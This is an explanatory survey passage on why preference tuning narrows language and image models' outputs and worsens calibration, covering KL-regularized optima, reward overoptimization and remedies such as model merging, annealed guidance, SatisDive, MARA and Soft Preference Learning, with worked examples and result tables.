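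Evaluating a trained model with new sampling seeds shows how much its score varies. A claim about the training method needs repeated training runs with new seeds, which show whether the method would produce a similar model again but take far more compute. Confidence intervals should be reported for both instruction adherence and output quality, because a small error in either can move a model on or off the Pareto front.

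Testing many settings also produces some differences by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed the original human ratings of min-p in twelve comparisons. Five favoured min-p at the usual 5% threshold, but only one did after they corrected for the number of tests. They also found that the original analysis had left out the ratings for plain temperature sampling, a third of all the scores. Leaving out a baseline can put a method on the front when it doesn't belong there, so a report should list every system and setting tested.

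### Curves across checkpoints

A tradeoff curve can also be drawn by varying training time. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and can plot what each one gained against what it lost without further training. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, did this for a small Qwen model that they trained to give less weight to power as a value. They used supervised fine-tuning in one run and DPO in another, and tested six checkpoints from each.

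The "tax" in this study is a measure of how strongly the model's judgements about different values shifted together, rather than a loss of quality. It would be high if changes in the model's view of power usually came with changes in its views of tradition and security. Lower is better because the developer wanted to change only one value. The table shows the checkpoints on each method's own front and the last checkpoint from each run.

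| Method and checkpoint | Gain | Tax | On the method's own front | On a joint front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 40 | −0.005 | 0.122 | Yes | No |
| DPO, 120 | 0.120 | 0.126 | Yes | Yes |
| DPO, 240 | 0.125 | 0.131 | Yes | Yes |
| DPO, 348 | 0.109 | 0.158 | No | No |
| Supervised, 120 | 0.029 | 0.112 | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised, 280 | −0.013 | 0.099 | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised, 348 | −0.008 | 0.128 | No | No |

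Reporting only the finished models would have made DPO look worse than it was, because its last checkpoint had a lower gain and a higher tax than checkpoint 120. But choosing the best checkpoint by its test scores would overstate DPO's benefit, which developers can avoid by choosing a checkpoint on one set of questions and reporting its scores on another.

Chen and Shen drew a separate front for each method. A joint front would exclude DPO's checkpoint 40, because supervised checkpoint 120 has both a higher gain and a lower tax. It would also show that only DPO achieved a substantial gain, although Chen and Shen write that supervised fine-tuning had the higher gain. Finer distinctions are less certain, because the tax had a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.02 in their experiments with prompts instead of training, larger than the 0.005 difference between DPO's checkpoints 120 and 240.

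## Why does the training objective narrow a model's outputs?

Preference tuning narrows a model's outputs partly because of the objective it optimizes. The reward, reference model and KL penalty together determine the best possible distribution of outputs. At common settings, this distribution is often much narrower than the reference model's, even with a perfect reward model. Other causes in real training runs include errors in the reward, raters' preference for familiar text and limits on what a model can represent.

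### Training without a KL penalty

Suppose a model can answer a request with any of three bedtime stories, and a reward model scores them 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9. The highest possible average score is 1.1, and the model reaches it only by giving the top-scoring story every time. Jena and colleagues prove more generally that if an image model is trained only to maximise expected reward, the optimum puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring image.

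The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the reward. A better reward model would change which image scores highest, but the optimum would still be a single image. The developers of DRaFT, which tunes image models by backpropagating through the reward, had instead blamed the loss of variety on deficiencies in existing rewards. Jena and colleagues call their result the inevitability of reward hacking, although it applies even to a reward that measures exactly what people want.

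The proof does not settle what happens when several outputs tie for the highest reward, as they do when a program gives every correct answer a 1 and every wrong answer a 0. Any mixture of correct answers then earns the maximum reward. A model that repeats one correct answer scores the same as a model that gives all of them, as Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*.

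Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show how training can break such a tie. In their simplified model, the push towards an answer equals its current probability times its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 40% and 20%, and wrong answers make up the other 40%. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the average reward is 0.6, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4. But the push is 0.16 for the more common answer and 0.08 for the rarer one, so the gap between them widens.

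Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable, but a real training run could end long before one answer takes over. Collapse slows as the wrong answers disappear, because each correct answer has an advantage of only 0.01 when the model is right 99% of the time. Their equation also covers only training on expected reward, and a KL penalty changes the optimum.

### The optimum with a KL penalty

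With the penalty, the best distribution of outputs for a given prompt is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In other words, multiply each output's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divide by $Z$ so that the results add up to 1. Dymetman gives a short proof. Let $J(q)$ be the value of the objective for any distribution $q$, meaning its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model. Inserting the definition of $\pi^*$ into the KL divergence between $q$ and $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives

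$$J(q)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q\,\|\,\pi^*\big]$$

The first term doesn't depend on $q$. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. The table shows the formula applied to the three stories.

| Story | Reward | Reference model | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.1 | Optimum, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
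| A | 1.1 | 30% | 33% | 59% | 98.9% |
| B | 1.0 | 50% | 49% | 36% | 1.1% |
| C | 0.9 | 20% | 18% | 5% | 0.003% |

At β = 0.02, the value that InstructGPT used, a difference of 0.1 in reward is enough to remove nearly all the variety.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, study the optimum by comparing two outputs at a time. The constant $Z$ cancels, which leaves

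$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

If the reference model gives two outputs equally often and their rewards differ by 0.1, the odds in favour of the higher-reward one are $e^{0.1/\beta}$. At β = 0.1, that is 2.7 to 1. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, it is $e^{100}$, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. β values therefore can't be compared directly between papers that scale rewards differently.

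When the better output is also the rarer one under the reference model, β determines which is more likely at the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, in which the reference model produces the lower-scoring output about 6.7 times as often as the other. After optimisation, the two are equally likely at β ≈ 0.13, and the better output is more likely only when β is smaller.

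If two outputs have equal rewards, the last term of the formula is zero, and they keep their reference odds at any β. For example, if the reference model gives one correct proof 15 times as often as another, so does the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues emphasise the drawback that training never raises the rarer proof's odds against the more common one. But it doesn't lower them either. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, lowering β towards zero brings the optimum close to what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as the reference model.

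The optimum can be right most of the time without a tiny β. If the reference model is right half the time, the optimum is right 90% of the time at β = 0.45, and if the reference model is right only 10% of the time, reaching 90% requires a β of about 0.23. The formula therefore predicts the most narrowing when acceptable outputs have slightly different rewards, as they do under a learned preference score.

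### Reverse and forward KL

The standard penalty averages over the tuned model's own outputs, which makes it a *reverse* KL divergence. *Forward* KL averages $\log(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta)$ over the reference model's outputs. Many researchers expect reverse KL to make a model concentrate on one peak of a distribution and forward KL to make it cover all the peaks, which suggests that replacing reverse KL with forward KL would restore variety.

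GX-Chen and colleagues trace this expectation to cases where a simple distribution is fitted to a complicated one. If a single bell curve is fitted to a target with two peaks, minimizing reverse KL makes it cover one peak, while minimizing forward KL makes it stretch across both. But a distribution flexible enough to match both peaks will do so under either objective.

In preference tuning, switching to a forward KL penalty gives a different optimum:

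$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

$\Lambda$ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Outputs with equal rewards still keep their reference odds. As β shrinks, $\Lambda$ moves closer to the highest reward, so the best output's denominator shrinks and its probability grows. For the three stories, the forward penalty gives story A 59% at β = 0.1, the same as the reverse penalty, and 89% at β = 0.02, where the reverse penalty gives 98.9%. The forward penalty narrows the outputs less sharply but doesn't prevent narrowing. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) likewise shows that replacing KL with another f-divergence, a family that includes both directions of KL, doesn't remove the objective's bias.

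### How small majorities become large ones

Preference data consists of choices rather than scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a share $p$ of people prefer output $y$ to output $y'$, the gap between their rewards is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Putting this into the ratio formula gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

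Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derive this result for both reinforcement learning and DPO in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. Suppose the reference model answers the sleep question equally often with a warm bath and a dull book, and 60% of people prefer the bath, giving odds of 1.5 to 1. At β = 0.1, the optimum raises those odds to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so it recommends the bath 98% of the time. The table shows how often the optimum gives the majority's choice for other values, again with equal reference odds.

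| People who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | Over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. They suggest that training at these values would make a model pick one of two near-synonyms almost every time, even if people hardly care which it uses. This is true when β is 0.01, but when β is 0.1, a 51% preference becomes only 60%.

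Some researchers blame the KL penalty for the loss of minority choices because a single coefficient, β, controls both the penalty for departing from the reference model and the incentive to keep outputs spread out. The KL divergence equals the cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the tuned model's outputs are under the reference model, minus the entropy, which measures how spread out those outputs are. When developers lower β to let the model depart from the reference model, they therefore also weaken the incentive to keep its outputs spread out. Removing the penalty entirely would make the loss worse, since the optimum would then give the majority's choice every time.

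Amplifying a majority isn't always harmful. If 80% of raters choose the correct answer and the rest have misread the question, the ideal model gives the correct answer every time. Slocum and colleagues accept that some disagreement between raters is noise, and that amplification can remove it much as a majority vote would. But when the disagreement reflects real differences in taste or opinion, amplification loses some of that variation. The same exponent could also explain some of the overconfidence that researchers find after preference tuning.

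### When the reward is wrong

A perfect reward would at least narrow the outputs towards good ones. Real reward models overrate some outputs, and training makes those more common as well. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. Smaller reward models learned from its choices, and the researchers then optimised a language model against those smaller models. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed

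$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the small reward model. More comparisons and larger reward models gave better results. Adding a KL penalty gave no higher true score at a given distance from the starting model, so its effect was like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, so developers can't avoid the problem by leaving out the separate reward model.

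How far a model can usefully move also depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified setting the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. With $p$ = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 37%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, the best true reward grew with the number of comparisons much as the theory predicts. However, the experiments selected among or reweighted existing responses and didn't train a new model. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference model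 can cost variety without raising the ceiling on true reward.

A KL penalty offers little protection if extreme errors in the reward are too common. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the reward as true quality plus an error, and call the error heavy-tailed if the probability of huge values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the reference model's output scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, so one output in a million scores above 1,000. If the tuned model produces such outputs one time in a thousand, its average reward rises by about 1 or more, while its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.006.

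Outputs that score above a million give the same gain with a KL penalty of about 0.00001. The model can therefore reach any level of reward with almost no penalty, while nearly all its outputs stay the same. The formula for the optimum fails in this case because $Z$ is infinite.

By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and unrelated to quality, weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit. The two open reward models they tested seemed light-tailed. They also searched for token strings that one of the models would overrate. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have increased the KL divergence by about 13 and the average reward by only about 0.02. But they think error and quality are probably related in practice, so the proof may not apply.

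*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes work suggesting that the outcome depends mainly on whether quality or error has the heavier tail. The penalty matters too. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that limiting Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large increases in an output's probability, keeps the reward finite where limiting KL can fail to do so.

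The bias of HPS towards glossy images shows that reward errors can reduce variety without being extreme. Lambert lists several possible sources of error, such as a reward model that can't fit the preferences or overfits its training data, but says researchers don't yet know which ones lead to over-optimisation.

### A taste for familiar text

The people who compare outputs may also favour conventional ones. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this *typicality bias* and connect it to findings in psychology, such as people's tendency to like what they have seen before. They tested for it in HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness, using 6,874 pairs of responses with matching correctness ratings. Annotators tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the response that a base model assigned a higher probability.

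If the reward equals true quality plus α times the logarithm of the reference probability, the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Among equally good outputs, the exponent then increases the odds of those the reference model already produced more often. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. At β = 0.1, an α of 0.57 would give an exponent of 6.7. If two jokes were equally funny and the reference model produced one twice as often as the other, the optimal model would produce it about 104 times as often.

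But the estimates use the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole response. For jokes of 100 tokens, the exponent would be about 1.06 and the odds would rise only from 2 to about 2.1. The data therefore support an effect in this direction, but not one so large. Responses with equal correctness ratings can also differ in clarity, so some of the apparent bias may be a reasonable preference for clearer text.

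Collecting more comparisons wouldn't remove a real typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward would preserve it, because the bias is in the preferences themselves.

### When the model can't represent the optimum

GX-Chen and colleagues assume a model flexible enough to match the optimum. Dymetman examines a model that isn't, using a toy language with three tokens and texts that are three tokens long. A text is correct if its first and last tokens match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible texts. The model picks each token using only the one before it, so its choice of the last token can't depend directly on the first. It therefore can't reproduce the filtered model, which gives all nine correct texts.

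Dymetman trained this model with a reward of 1 for correct texts and several values of β. At β = 0.2, 97% of its output was the three texts that repeat a single token (000, 111 and 222). At β = 0.1, 97% of its output was 000. Dymetman argues that repeating one correct answer is easy for a limited model, while giving all of them in the right proportions is hard or impossible. At a small β, the reward for being correct outweighs everything else, so training moves towards the easy solution.

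The model's limits explain only part of this collapse. A model of this type that is always correct can produce at most three different texts, one for each middle token. But a mixture of 000, 111 and 222 is also always correct, and it scores better on the objective than 000 alone because it can stay closer to the reference model. The drop from three texts to one is therefore a failure to find the optimum. Dymetman saw a similar failure in a less restricted model that could represent the filtered model exactly. Starting from a model already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced that failure.

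A large language model uses all the preceding text to choose each token, so it is far less limited than this toy model. Still, Dymetman cites work suggesting that even a simple check, such as whether a text contains a certain word, may define a distribution that such models can't match. The argument about real models is a qualitative prediction and has not been proved.

### How well does the theory fit the evidence?

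The image experiments fit the theory best, because researchers could compare a model before and after training on a reward. For example, when Flow-GRPO trained an image model on PickScore, the model's sample images stayed varied only with a KL penalty.

In language models, much of the narrowing happens in supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward and no β. Its training loss is lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of its training data, so narrow data is a more likely cause than the reward objective. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that supervised fine-tuning isn't inherently biased towards collapse. Depending on the model and dataset, outputs could be less or more varied than the target, and fine-tuning could correct either problem. Karouzos and colleagues likewise attribute the differences between Olmo 3's training routes to the data.

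The two explanations may overlap. DeepSeek-R1, one of the Think model's two teachers, was trained with GRPO, so some of the narrowness in the supervised data could be an indirect effect of reward training. Karouzos and colleagues' experiment can't show how much.

Other results differ from what the optimum predicts. A small Qwen model trained on mathematics with correctness as the reward came to use fewer approaches, even among its correct solutions. All correct solutions earn the same reward, so the objective gives no reason for this narrowing, with or without a KL penalty. The cause must lie in the training process or in the model's limits. Karouzos and colleagues also suggest that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty can partly reverse the narrowing caused by DPO, although the effect they saw was modest.

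Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty made summaries of the same post more alike, which is harder to explain. The penalty should have kept the tuned model closer to the supervised one, whose outputs were more varied. Training runs usually stop before they reach the optimum, and the penalty coefficient β also affects the path they take, but neither fact is a reason to expect less varied summaries.

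## Which methods reduce the costs?

Several methods recover much of the variety or calibration that preference tuning removes. They change the finished model, the way it samples, the training objective or reward, or the data. Each has a drawback. For example, merging a tuned model with its base model improves calibration but weakens instruction following and undoes much of the safety training.

### Merging the base and tuned models

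The simplest method is to average the model's weights from before and after tuning. This requires both sets of weights but no further training, and the developer chooses the tuned model's share. Hu and colleagues did this for models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with tuned shares from 0.1 to 0.9. They mostly used spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, but plain averaging usually gave similar results.

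On GPQA's science questions, a Llama-3.1-8B merge with a tuned share of 0.7 scored 33.0% with an ECE of 0.065. It was more accurate and better calibrated than the tuned model, which scored 29.1% with an ECE of 0.320, but it hardly differed from the base model, which scored 31.5% with an ECE of 0.058. The reason to merge is to keep the tuned model's other abilities. The table shows how far that worked, with accuracy on hard competition mathematics in the last column.

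| Model | Tuned share | MMLU-Pro (%) | ECE on MMLU-Pro | IFEval (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 (base) | 32.7 | 0.059 | 7.8 | 5.9 |
| | 0.7 | 37.5 | 0.054 | 28.8 | 13.0 |
| | 0.9 | 37.7 | 0.064 | 39.2 | 15.3 |
| | 1 (tuned) | 37.7 | 0.191 | 73.0 | 19.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0 (base) | 42.4 | 0.024 | 19.4 | 16.3 |
| | 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.265 | 47.5 | 43.0 |
| | 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.430 | 76.2 | 55.1 |
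| | 1 (tuned) | 39.8 | 0.533 | 77.1 | 55.8 |

At a share of 0.9, Llama regained almost all its calibration on MMLU-Pro but lost nearly half its IFEval score. At the same share, Gemma kept its IFEval score but stayed badly overconfident. Hu and colleagues suggest 0.5 as a default, which would lower Gemma's IFEval score by almost 30 points. They also say the best merges dominate the tuned model, which is true of accuracy and calibration on a single test, but none of the merges in their full results matched the tuned model on IFEval.

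Merging removes safety training even faster. Hu and colleagues used ToxiGen, a test of toxic text on which higher scores are safer. The tuned Gemma-3-12B scored 86.4, the merge with a share of 0.9 scored 58.2, and the base model scored 43.2. For Qwen2.5-7B, the tuned model scored 82.8, the merge with the same share scored 58.1, and the base model scored 60.3. They argue that no merge is less safe than the base model, which is already public. All their Qwen merges scored slightly below the base model, although gaps of one to three points may be chance.

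Merging helped with a task that depends on a realistic spread of answers. On SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the answers of groups of people, the best merge scored 20.4, against 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the tuned one. Hu and colleagues chose the best mixing proportion using the test results, so a developer who had to choose it in advance might gain less.

### Fine-tuning for calibration

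Xiao and colleagues fine-tune a preference-tuned model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers. They compute the loss only on the answer letter. A model that assigns 99% probability to a wrong letter incurs a large loss, so training reduces that kind of overconfidence most.

They compared this with temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores for the options by one constant, chosen to minimise ECE on a set of labelled questions. Dividing by a constant never changes which option ranks first, so accuracy stays the same. The table gives ECE on new questions from the datasets used in training, then on ARC-Challenge, a science test they left out of training.

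| Model | Preference-tuned | Temperature scaling | Calibration-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195, 0.121 | 0.113, 0.068 | 0.024, 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142, 0.085 | 0.060, 0.022 | 0.038, 0.033 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156, 0.133 | 0.067, 0.116 | 0.054, 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201, 0.132 | 0.080, 0.099 | 0.065, 0.042 |

Fine-tuning gave the lowest ECE on familiar datasets for every model and raised accuracy there by one to four points. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling, which fits a single number, did slightly better for two of the four models. It also did best on familiar datasets for all four models under a stricter form of ECE that covers the probability given to every option instead of only the top one.

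A second version also trains on the text of the questions and adds a penalty for miscalibration. The penalty sorts the training questions into bins by confidence and pulls the model's confidence in each bin towards its accuracy there. Llama's accuracy on familiar datasets rose from 62% to 83%, but on ARC-Challenge it was 80% with either version. Most of the extra accuracy therefore seems specific to the familiar datasets. ECE on them was higher than with the first version, at 0.090.

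Neither version did much harm to the model's chat replies. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, the first version won 46% to 62% of the time against the original models. But all the calibration tests were multiple choice, so a model calibrated on the letters A to D could still sound overconfident in a written answer.

### Using the base image model for the first steps

Image models offer a repair that has no obvious counterpart in text. The early denoising steps settle the broad composition of a picture, and the late ones add detail. Jena and colleagues therefore let the base model control the early steps and hand over gradually to the tuned one, a method they call annealed importance guidance (AIG). At each step $t$, the sampler uses a weighted average of the two models' predictions:

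$$\gamma(t)\,f_{\mathrm{base}}(x_t,t)+\big(1-\gamma(t)\big)\,f_{\mathrm{tuned}}(x_t,t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the partly denoised image, and the weight $\gamma(t)$ goes from 1 at the start, when the image is pure noise, to 0 at the end. A user can change the schedule for each request without retraining, but every step that mixes the models requires a prediction from both.

Jena and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and XL on PickScore and on HPS v2, then plotted reward against four measures of how well the images covered the base model's range. They compared AIG with eight strengths of KL penalty, each of which took 32 GPU-hours of training, and with a range of adapter scales, which blend the base and tuned models in the same proportion at every step. AIG had the best curve for the models tuned on PickScore, followed by adapter scaling. Its lead was smaller for those tuned on HPS v2, where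 the KL penalty came second.

Those curves plot the same reward that was used in training, but CLIP's score for prompt match provides some independent evidence. AIG scored higher than adapter scaling on a general set of prompts and on three of four style-specific groups. The exception was photographs. Reward training had made the pictures look like cartoons, and AIG keeps more of that look because the tuned model controls the final steps.

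In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people compared sets of nine images from AIG and from the plain tuned model. They favoured AIG for variety and quality, and rated it no worse on prompt match. Giving every participant equal weight barely changed the results. However, the plain tuned model had no KL penalty or reduced adapter scale, so the study doesn't show that people would prefer AIG to those remedies, which are more familiar or take less compute.

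AIG also can't fix much that the base model gets wrong early. If the base model places three giraffes in a picture that should have four, the tuned model takes over too late to add another. Jena and colleagues accordingly found a large improvement in quality but no significant improvement in adherence.

### Raising the worst image in a batch

Someone who asks for four pictures wants four usable options, and an average score can hide one bad picture among three good ones. Zhai, Kasa and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, therefore measure a batch by its worst image and by how much its images differ. Their method, SatisDive, works entirely during sampling:

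1. At certain denoising steps, predict what each finished image will look like and score it with a reward model.
2. Set a cutoff a fixed distance Δ below the best score in the batch.
3. Adjust the unfinished images, mainly to raise the scores of those below the cutoff and to push those above it apart.
4. In the second half of denoising, replace any image that seems unlikely to reach the cutoff with a copy of one that has. Random noise and the push for variety then separate the copies.

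Suppose Δ is 0.5 and the four images score 1.4, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.3. The cutoff is 0.9, so SatisDive mostly makes the first three more different and the fourth better. A smaller Δ demands more similar scores and leaves less room for variety. Written as a quantity to minimise, the objective is

$$\sum_k \mathrm{softplus}\!\left(\frac{\tau-r_k}{\beta_r}\right)+\mathrm{softplus}\!\left(\frac{\delta-D}{\beta_d}\right)$$

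where $r_k$ is the score of image $k$, τ is the cutoff, $D$ is the average distance between images and δ is a target for it. Pairs of high-scoring images count most towards $D$, so a strange but bad picture adds little. The softplus function, $\ln(1+e^z)$, is close to zero for images well above the cutoff and grows steadily below it. The constants $\beta_r$ and $\beta_d$ set how sharp that change is.

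The table shows results for SANA-1.6B, a flow model, with ImageReward guiding the sampling. FK steering and VASR repeatedly copy the highest-scoring unfinished images, while NegToMe makes images differ more from each other without using their scores. The fourth column gives the share of images that beat the untuned sampler's median score. HPSv3 was not used in the sampling.

| Method | Worst image's reward | Variety (DreamSim) | Share above the floor | HPSv3 |
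|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.41 | 0.706 | 50% | 7.53 |
| NegToMe | −0.29 | 0.879 | 38% | 5.98 |
| FK steering | 1.06 | 0.254 | 63% | 7.98 |
| VASR | 1.23 | 0.046 | 65% | 8.01 |
| SatisDive, Δ = 0.3 | 1.29 | 0.591 | 74% | 7.74 |

SatisDive beat the steering methods on both reward and variety, but only its advantage in variety is well supported. Its images scored higher on HPSv3 than ordinary ones but lower than those from FK steering or VASR. Zhai and colleagues varied the settings of both SatisDive and FK steering. At equal variety, SatisDive's worst image scored up to 0.70 higher than FK steering's on SANA and up to 0.43 higher on FLUX, where HPSv3 was the guiding reward. They ran the other methods in the main comparison only at recommended settings.

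The method is meant to keep every image above a reward floor but doesn't guarantee it. On FLUX, 55% of its images met the floor, compared with 50% for ordinary sampling, and variety fell from 0.663 to 0.555. Zhai and colleagues prove that raising a strict floor traces out a Pareto front, but their proof requires a diversity measure that depends only on which images are possible. Average distance also depends on how often each image appears, so it could rise if a strict floor removed one very common image.

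The SatisDive experiments used released models without tuning them further. The method is therefore an alternative to more preference tuning, and the main results do not show how it would compare with a tuned model such as Flow-GRPO's. It also adds scoring and gradient calculations to every batch, whereas a tuned model needs extra computation only once.

### Giving all good outputs the same probability

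Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA) changes the reward so that the optimum is no longer narrow. GX-Chen and colleagues choose a threshold τ for a good output and an anchor $z$, which is the good output that the reference model gives most often. The new reward is

$$\bar r(y)=\begin{cases} r(y) & \text{if } r(y)<\tau\\[2pt] r(z)+\beta\big(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big) & \text{if } r(y)\ge\tau\end{cases}$$

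The bonus for a rare output exactly offsets its low reference probability, so every output at or above the threshold is equally likely at the optimum. For the three bedtime stories with rewards of 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9, a model at the ordinary optimum with β = 0.02 almost always tells the first one. With a threshold of 1.0, a model at MARA's optimum tells the first and second stories about 49.9% of the time each. In practice, the trainer picks the anchor from each batch of outputs and can set the threshold at an upper percentile of the batch's rewards.

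GX-Chen and colleagues first trained a small Qwen model to answer with either 1 or 2, both of which earned full reward. Across a range of penalty strengths and seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs settled on one answer. Many of the MARA runs gave the two answers nearly equally often.

They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on ordinary user requests, using one reward model for training and another for testing. They compared MARA with GRPO and RLOO, another reinforcement learning method. The table shows two versions of MARA, one for each direction of the KL penalty.

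| Model | Training reward | Held-out reward | Distinct n-grams | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

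MARA's quality gain carried over to the reward model it hadn't trained on, where both versions did better than the baselines. The evidence on diversity is mixed. The number of distinct answers rose clearly only with the forward penalty, and diversity of meaning, measured with embeddings, stayed below its original level and was no better than with GRPO. GX-Chen and colleagues nonetheless summarise MARA as improving diversity with no loss in quality. The results also include only one configuration of each baseline, so a different penalty strength might have narrowed the gap with MARA.

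MARA depends heavily on the reward model correctly identifying which answers clear the threshold. An ordinary KL penalty makes bizarre text unlikely even if its reward score is too high, because the reference model gives such text very low probability. MARA removes that protection above the threshold, so nonsense that is wrongly scored above it gets the same target probability as a good answer. This matters less when a program can check every answer, or when training stops well before the optimum.

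### Separating variety from closeness to the reference model

Soft Preference Learning splits the KL penalty into its two parts and gives each its own coefficient. Slocum and colleagues maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)]+\alpha\,H(\pi)-\beta\,H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy, or spread, of the outputs and $H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is their cross-entropy with the reference model. If α equals β, this is the standard objective. They also derive a version of the DPO loss, so the method can train directly on preference pairs.

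In the example of the warm bath and the dull book, with β kept at 0.1, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the bath's share of recommendations from 98% to 88%, and α = 1 gives the true split of 60 to 40. But a larger α also flattens the reference model's distribution. When α is twice β, a reply that the reference model produces 100 times less often than another becomes only 10 times less likely, before accounting for the reward. Some of those unlikely replies are bad, and quality falls at high α.

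The ratio α/β works like a sampling temperature for whole replies. Ordinary temperature flattens the probability distribution for each token separately, and one bad token can spoil the rest of the reply. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, a DPO model sampled at a temperature of 1.4 started writing a story about a doctor but ended up producing fragments of code.

They trained Mistral-7B on the same preference data with DPO and with their method, Soft Preference Learning. They then plotted each of three quality measures against each of three diversity measures, varying the DPO model's temperature under four samplers. Soft Preference Learning beat DPO with ordinary temperature sampling on all nine plots, and beat DPO with every sampler on six. One of the quality measures was Arena-Hard, a benchmark of mostly technical requests that was not used in training, so the gain isn't confined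 to the training reward. However, they ran each of the other three samplers (min-p, top-p and top-k) at only one value of its own parameter.

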